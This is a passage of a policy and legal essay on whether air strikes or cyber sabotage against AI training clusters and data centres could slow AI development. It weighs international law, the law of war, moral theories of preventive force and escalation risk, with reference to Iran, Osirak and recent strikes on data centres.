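The attack shows that cheap drones can put a modern data centre out of action, and that backup sites in the same country are poor protection against an enemy who can hit several at once. It does not show whether force can halt AI development. Iran was retaliating in a war, against an American company in countries that host American forces, and did not demand that anyone limit their AI work. The sites sold general cloud services and were not known to be training a frontier model. A training run would have been much harder to move than an app, because the developer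 would have needed tens of thousands of free chips in one place.

### Reactors, depots and training clusters

The ratings for the training cluster below are judgements from how AI development works, since nobody has tried.

| | Reactor | Missile depot | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker find it? | Usually, unless disguised | Often, but the stock moves | The building yes, its work no |
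| Time to rebuild | Years | As long as new deliveries take | Months, if chips are available |
| What survives | Usually scientists and designs, sometimes nuclear material | Suppliers and trained crews | Staff, code and saved weights |
| Wish to continue | Grew in Iraq, apparently faded in Syria | Unchanged for Hezbollah | Unknown |

A large cluster of AI chips is easier to find than uranium stored in a tunnel. But a reactor has few uses, whereas the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A satellite photograph doesn't show which they are doing, so an attacker would need a source inside the company or access to its network. An attacker who got this wrong would destroy a civilian business.

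How quickly a developer could rebuild after a strike depends mostly on how quickly it can get chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months. A Chinese developer could not simply order replacements from Nvidia. If it lost the 29,000 chips of the earlier example and needed two Huawei chips to replace each one, the replacements would take four weeks of Huawei's entire output, at Bresnick's estimate of 750,000 chips a year. Replacing a cluster ten times as large would take about nine months of that output. Chip controls would therefore make a strike on China more damaging than the same strike on the United States, where replacements are easier to get.

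Better training methods would make up for part of the loss. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer that lost 40% of its chips and never replaced them could, after five and a half months, do the planned run in the planned time with its remaining chips. A bombed reactor does not recover in this way. The developer would still fall behind its rivals, who would have the better methods and all their chips.

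Strikes on nuclear programmes and on AI data centres differ most in what survives them. Iraq still had its scientists after Osirak, and Iran has lost key specialists but may still have its enriched uranium. That uranium stays in one place unless someone moves it, whereas AI developers frequently save copies of a partly trained model in case a machine fails. If they keep a copy in another city, they would lose the chips and a few hours of training in a strike, and could resume from the copy once they found somewhere to run it. The researchers would probably survive too, since few of them work in the data centre. An attacker who wanted to remove the knowledge as well would have to kill them, as Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

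An attack's effect on a government's determination is the hardest to predict. Syria's reactor was a secret that Assad could quietly abandon. A leading AI company earns billions, employs thousands and does work that its government regards as a matter of national power, so it looks more like Iran's programme than Syria's. An attack on a cluster might also change how the next one is built. Reiter writes that after the attack on Osirak, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, hide their heat, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

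## When force to stop proliferation would be lawful or morally justified

Delaying a weapons programme for years does not make an attack legal, and even a legal attack could be morally wrong. Lawyers also separate whether a state may use force at all from what its forces may hit once fighting has begun. A data centre full of military servers can therefore be a lawful target in a war that the attacker had no right to start.

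### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" by one state against another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 lets the Security Council authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace. A state may also agree to let foreign forces operate on its territory, in which case they are not using force against it.

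The UN Security Council can authorise force before any attack, so it could lawfully approve a strike on a weapons programme years from completion. Authorisation would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In its resolutions on the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, the Council imposed sanctions but did not authorise force. The two leading AI powers could each veto a resolution authorising force against their own data centres.

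The ban also covers threats, which is a problem for MAIM because its supporters want governments to announce what they would sabotage and when. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, said in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. So if bombing a rival's data centre in peacetime would break the Charter, threatening to bomb it probably would too. States make such threats anyway, and other states rarely hold them to account.

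### How imminent an attack must be

In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to an opinion article in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, this is still the prevailing standard for self-defence before an attack.

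Some governments and lawyers read Article 51 as allowing force only once an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack but disagree about what "imminent" means. According to Middle East Eye, the defender must have clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and only a short time left to prevent it. On a looser view, the expected attack can be some way off, as long as this is the last chance to stop it. Federica D'Alessandra, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says that a "last window" defence of the 2025 strikes would depend on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon.

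The looser view makes sense for weapons that leave no time to respond, but only if the defender has firm evidence that its rival has decided to attack. Without that requirement, it would justify almost any preventive war, because a weapons programme is always easier to destroy before it is finished.

A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a state facing a danger that is not imminent should take its case to the Security Council. The Statesman also lists the International Court of Justice (ICJ) among those that categorically reject preventive self-defence, which slightly overstates the court's position. In a 2005 case about Ugandan troops in the Congo, the ICJ held that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not permit force to protect a state's perceived security interests, but it has avoided ruling on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack.

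Grimal and Pollard (2023) would relax the standard. They argue that AI systems could assess threats well enough for anticipatory self-defence to cover some uses of force against dangers that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. But an earlier warning also leaves more time for sanctions and negotiation, which makes it harder to claim that force was necessary.

### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

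Israel told the UN Security Council that it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence, to prevent Iraq from one day building nuclear weapons. Twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. They noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the agency was satisfied with how they had worked, and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. A state has less reason to admit inspectors if its neighbours may bomb the inspected site anyway.

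Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, explained that the United States voted for the resolution because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This narrower objection would not rule out a strike after diplomacy had failed. The Council imposed no sanctions. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, but their silence is a weak precedent because Israel did not admit to the raid and so made no legal claim that others could accept.

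The United States and Britain relied mainly on old Security Council resolutions to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Council had authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 1991 it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The two governments argued that Iraq's failure to meet this condition, which the Council confirmed in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, revived the 1990 authorisation. Many people nonetheless remember the invasion as a test of preventive self-defence, because President Bush's security strategy of 2002 had claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain.

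The American and British ambassadors had weakened this argument by telling the Council that Resolution 1441 contained no automatic trigger for war. Their governments sought a further resolution and gave up when they could not get it passed. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, had advised privately that there was a reasonable case for revival but that a new resolution was the safest course. He also wrote that international law recognised no right of pre-emption beyond a proportionate response to an imminent attack. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2004 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the war illegal.

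Israel said in June 2025 that Iran was close to having a nuclear bomb. Adil Ahmad Haque, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), found no Iranian attack on Israel that was under way, imminent or impending when Israel began bombing. The American strikes depended on Israel's claim of self-defence, ANU Reporter explains, because a state can help defend an ally only if the ally has a right to defend itself. In a debate published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued instead that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, so lawyers should not judge the strikes as a new resort to force. Iran had launched two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and supported armed groups that were fighting Israel.

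The strikes of February 2026 are harder to defend on any of these grounds. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* reports a broad consensus among international lawyers that they exceeded Article 51. Its writers had accepted the ongoing-war argument in 2025, but they point out that ceasefires had since ended or sharply reduced the fighting, and that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, had been open to treating the 2025 attack as anticipatory self-defence, but saw no case for treating the 2026 strikes that way. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, told Middle East Eye that an attack during negotiations was "hardly a defensive act that was strictly necessary".

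American officials gave several reasons for the 2026 attack on Iran. The ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, a claim he later walked back. Under Rubio's argument, a state could gain a right of self-defence by knowing that its ally was about to start a war. The White House's report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack.

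UKLFI's *Briefing note on the Legality of Military Action*, from a group of lawyers who support Israel, answers critics by dating the armed conflict back decades. This would solve the problem of imminence, but it would also let any two states with a long history of violence bomb each other whenever they liked. The ban on force is most needed between such states.

Governments judged the 2026 strikes less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported them, and Germany declined to judge their legality. Belgium's foreign minister said that the strikes broke the rules but were "justified for global security". Spain and Italy denied that they were legal, while China and Russia condemned them. Just Security argues that the idea that force can be "illegal but legitimate", which many governments applied to NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo, is returning. It also points to signs of an older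 doctrine of self-preservation, under which a state's survival comes before its legal obligations.

A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would probably invoke self-preservation too. The writers think this doctrine is dangerous because any state can claim that its survival is at stake. Much of the sympathy for the strikes also came from Iran's conduct, including the killing of thousands of protesters in January 2026. A government that bombed a commercial data centre in a respected country could not count on the same sympathy.

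### Whether building an AI system could be an armed attack

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. It added that no general rule limits how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself, except those the state has accepted. Building a missile or training an AI model is therefore not an armed attack. Lubin (2025) objects in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that this leaves the development of disruptive military technology to contractors and commanders until a war begins, and he wants international law to apply earlier.

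Whether an AI project could be an imminent attack depends on what its owner intends to do. If a government was training a model to disable a neighbour's power grid and had already decided to use it, the neighbour might have a case for acting before training finished, at least on the last-window view. The neighbour would need evidence of that decision, such as orders or war plans. The model's high score on a hacking test would not be enough, because most states have weapons they never use against a particular neighbour. A government that only wants to lead in AI has not decided to attack anyone, even if its rivals fear what it might do with the lead.

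The loss-of-control danger that worries Yudkowsky fits self-defence even less well, since nobody intends an attack and the builder would be among the victims. The danger is more like an accident that threatens people across a border. In March 1967 the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, but no state protested. Lawyers cite the bombing as an example of necessity, a plea that can excuse a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent danger. However, the plea cannot excuse aggression. The tanker's crew had also left the ship, and the wreck lay on no state's territory, whereas a data centre has workers inside and a government that will treat the bombing as an attack.

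### When sabotage counts as force

The *Tallinn Manual*, written by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would be one. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

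By that standard, the first steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would probably not be force, because hackers who corrupt a training run leave the chips intact. Disabling the cooling so that the chips burned out would look much more like Stuxnet. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that carefully designed cyber tools could impede China's AI development without crossing the threshold of force. Depending on how the attacker used them, these tools might also avoid the separate ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

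Sabotage that stays below the threshold of force may still be illegal. The African Union's 55 members hold that a state breaks the law whenever it enters computer systems on foreign territory without permission. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists. Lawfare notes that customary law depends on consistent practice as well as the number of states that endorse a rule, and the most capable states routinely hack one another. France has said that a cyber operation may count as force even without physical damage. A government that lost a training run worth billions of dollars to sabotage would have a strong reason to adopt the French view.

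The threshold also determines how the victim may reply. A state that suffers unlawful sabotage short of an armed attack may take peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation, but may not bomb the saboteur. The law therefore discourages open attacks more than covert sabotage, which is also easier to get away with.

### Data centres as targets in war

Once a war has begun, both sides must follow the same rules about targets, whoever started it. They may attack only military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the standard definition to the strikes in the Gulf. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The armed forces must be using that particular building,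 or be almost certain to use it later, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough.

A data centre that runs a model for choosing bombing targets would qualify as a military objective, but one that trained the model before the war and has done no military work since would not. A cluster training the army's next model would probably qualify because of its planned use. A cluster training a general commercial model is harder to classify, because the armed forces may or may not adopt the finished model. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, which might cover an AI company that pays a lot of tax. Most other states reject this broader definition.

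An attacker that doubts whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a data centre can be a military objective but finds that the public record does not show that these were.

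Most data centres serve civilians and soldiers from the same building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, says that attackers must weigh that loss against the military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* proposes assessing the building, the servers and the data separately. This is sensible for a cyberattack that can target particular servers, but less useful for an airstrike, since a fire will probably destroy the other servers too.

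SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. Such a rule would be easier to apply than the present one, but it would give armies a reason to move their systems into civilian data centres unless it also prohibited them from doing so. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the related problem of data centre staff. Civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in the fighting, which an engineer training a commercial model does not do.

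Data centres became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine in autumn 2026. In September, Russia's defence ministry said that Ukrainian centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for the armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox". In October it named four more centres it had struck and said it aimed to disrupt communications, military logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). These are valid military reasons if they are true of each building, though the joke suggests that the ministry at least welcomed cutting off civilians.

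Ukraine then hit three of the six large data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search company. The Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the strikes retaliation, and that the resulting failures affected taxi apps, digital wallets and glucose monitors. Retaliation is not a legal defence here, because both countries have joined a treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show what each site did for Russia's military. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who expect repairs to take months or years. The damage to Russian AI may be serious, but neither government offered to stop if the other limited its AI work.

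### Moral arguments about striking first

The Times of Israel reported that some people thought the 2026 strikes on Iran were moral even if they were illegal. Philosophers have debated for decades whether illegal force can be moral, mostly with armies and nuclear weapons in mind.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), finds the Caroline standard too strict, because a state can often see an attack coming before the last moment. But he rejects wars fought only to keep a rival from growing stronger. He allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires an obvious intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

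Walzer's conditions rule out attacking a state that has become powerful but has threatened nobody. But intent is hard to judge, even in his own example of the 1967 war. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet that year, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop movements did not prove an attack was coming. AI poses a deeper problem, because a developer who might lose control of a superintelligence intends no injury, so Walzer's first condition would never be met, however great the danger. One could extend his theory to treat recklessness after clear warnings as a hostile act, but the attacker would then have to show that the developer was reckless, which AI experts dispute.

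David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues that if every state had a right to attack a growing danger, rivals who might have lived in peace would have a reason to strike first. If India may attack Pakistan because Pakistan is arming, then Pakistan, knowing this, has reason to fear India and acquires the same right. Each state's right makes it more dangerous to the other. For this reason, and because governments tend to misjudge threats, Luban rejects a general right to preventive war. He would allow a right to preventive war only against rogue states, meaning militaristic states with a violent record that are building up the means to attack.

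Luban's argument is especially strong for the United States and China, since each could cite the other's data centres as grounds for attack. Its weak point is the exception for rogues, because the attacker decides who counts as one, and Chinese and American officials would give different lists. Someone who expects human extinction might also accept a rule that caused several extra wars if it prevented that outcome. Luban could reply that governments would use the rule far more often than the danger was real, as the false alarms in the earlier example suggest.

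In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose improving how states decide on preventive attacks instead of prohibiting such attacks. A state would present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking and agree in advance to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found that the danger had been unreal, the attacker would pay compensation or face other penalties. If they found it real, states that had opposed the attack would share the costs. A coalition of democracies could hear the case if the Council was deadlocked.

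Under this scheme the United States would have owed Iraq a great deal after the 2003 invasion, and might have looked at its evidence more carefully beforehand. But it is hard to imagine anyone collecting from a superpower. A public hearing would also give a developer time to copy its weights to another country. The later investigation would be even harder, because inspectors could search Iraq for chemical weapons, but after a strike on a training run they would have to decide whether an unfinished model would have become dangerous.

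In *Striking First* (2008), Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, proposes four tests for whether force is justified. Lethality is how much harm the threat would do, and likelihood is how probable that harm is. Legitimacy covers whether force is necessary and proportionate, and whether the decision followed proper deliberation. Legality covers the conduct of both sides, so attacking a state that was defying a Security Council resolution would be easier to justify than attacking one that was obeying the law.

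Superintelligence may be extremely lethal, but the likelihood of that harm is disputed, and legality counts against the attacker because training a model breaks no international rule. Doyle's tests identify useful considerations for a government to debate, but they include no fixed way to weigh one against another. Officials could therefore defend a strike by arguing that lethality outweighs everything else, or oppose it by arguing that legality does.

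### Weighing the consequences

Whatever else a justification requires, an attack should be expected to do more good than harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* without the attack and *r* with it, and the catastrophe would do harm *H*. Let *A* be the expected harm of the attack itself, *q* the chance that it starts a larger war, and *W* the harm of that war. Force helps only if

(*p* − *r*) × *H* > *A* + *q* × *W*

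Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike would lower that to 4% but carry a 2% chance of an equally bad war. The strike would remove one percentage point of risk and add two, so it would increase expected harm even before counting the people killed in the strike itself. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe below 3% or carry less than a 1% chance of war.

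The answer changes if the war would be much less bad than the catastrophe. With *W* at 10 instead of 100, the 2% chance of war adds only 0.2 to the expected harm, and the same strike looks worthwhile unless the direct harm exceeds 0.8. This explains much of the disagreement about the air strikes Yudkowsky proposed. He compares a nuclear war that some people would survive with human extinction. A critic may accept that comparison and still doubt that a strike would lower the risk of extinction by even one percentage point.

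There are good reasons for that doubt. In the earlier example of intelligence warnings, only about a third of the alarms were true. A strike that lowered the risk by three percentage points when the alarm was true, and not at all when it was false, would lower it by about one point on average. Yet every strike, including those on harmless projects, would carry the full risk of war. A strike that only delays a project also removes less of the danger than one that ends it. The delay helps if people use the time to make AI safer or reach an agreement, but the risk could rise if the developer rebuilds in secret.

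The comparison should also include alternatives to force. If an inspection agreement would lower the risk from 5% to 4% with no chance of war, a strike with the same benefit is hard to defend even if it satisfies the inequality. The inequality also leaves out people's rights. A strike that killed a hundred engineers who had done nothing wrong could satisfy it, so most moral theories would treat meeting it as necessary but not sufficient.

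The inputs are guesses, and a leader who has already decided to attack can choose guesses that support the decision. But if the guesses are written down, critics can at least see which ones to challenge.

### A nuclear-armed state's training cluster

Suppose American intelligence believes a Chinese cluster is a few months from producing superintelligence, or Chinese intelligence believes this of an American one. No armed attack has occurred and none is known to be planned, so on most readings Article 51 of the UN Charter does not permit force in self-defence. The target could also veto any Security Council authorisation, and Walzer's condition of hostile intent is not met. These objections would hold even if the target had no nuclear weapons, but a frightened government might ignore them, as governments have done before.

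Even for a government willing to break the law, the risk of escalation should be decisive. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay AI development without stopping it. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither cyberattacks nor strikes ever halted development. The sample was small, but it suggests that sabotage would only modestly reduce the risk from AI. Sabotage could also start a war between nuclear powers, and even a 1% chance of that may be too much.

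Strong evidence that a training run would kill everyone within weeks would reverse this conclusion. But a government would have trouble getting such evidence from abroad. Scher warns that even testers with access to a model cannot establish the upper limit of its abilities.

### A site that breaches a treaty its host signed

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a draft treaty whose Article XII sets legal terms for last-resort strikes on AI hardware. A strike requires credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has ended, and a council of members reviews the action afterwards. Members also promise not to treat a properly limited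 strike as aggression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a similar clause. According to its notes, stating the conditions openly makes the deterrent clearer and may help prevent abuse.

Without such a clause, a breach of the treaty would justify countermeasures but not bombing. The draft calls strikes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but its members cannot make training a model an armed attack by agreeing to call it one, because the Charter overrides other treaties. The host state's consent would be a better legal basis. States accepted something similar in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

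Consent therefore decides this case, and it is uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can agree years in advance to an attack that it opposes when the time comes. The draft also applies to states that never joined, and they have consented to nothing. Even for a member, "credible evidence" is a loose standard if the attacker judges it alone. The certifying agency should make that judgement before the strike as well as after it. (The draft uses two different abbreviations for the agency, which its lawyers would want to fix.)

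### A group's servers in a state unable to act

Suppose an armed group has downloaded a model, installed it on rented servers in a country whose government controls little of its territory, and begun using it to plan an attack with an engineered virus. The threatened state should first ask that government for permission to use force. A government too weak to raid the site itself may welcome the help, and its consent would make the operation lawful.

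If the host refuses or does not answer, the threatened state might rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes it as a controversial reading of self-defence that permits force against a group on another state's territory if the group has carried out an armed attack and the host will not or cannot deal with it. The United States used this argument to justify its 2014 strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Many governments reject the doctrine because in practice it lets strong states decide whether weak ones have failed to deal with such groups.

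This case depends on whether the group is about to attack. If the threatened state has intercepted orders and knows that the group has the virus, a strike meets Walzer's conditions, and it also meets the Caroline standard if there is no time to do anything else. There is also little risk of a great-power war. If the group only has a capable model, the state has no more right to bomb it than to bomb anyone else who downloaded the same file. Destroying the servers also wouldn't remove the capability, because the group could download the model again. A strike could be justified only to stop the attack, and the laboratory with the virus would probably be a better target than the servers.
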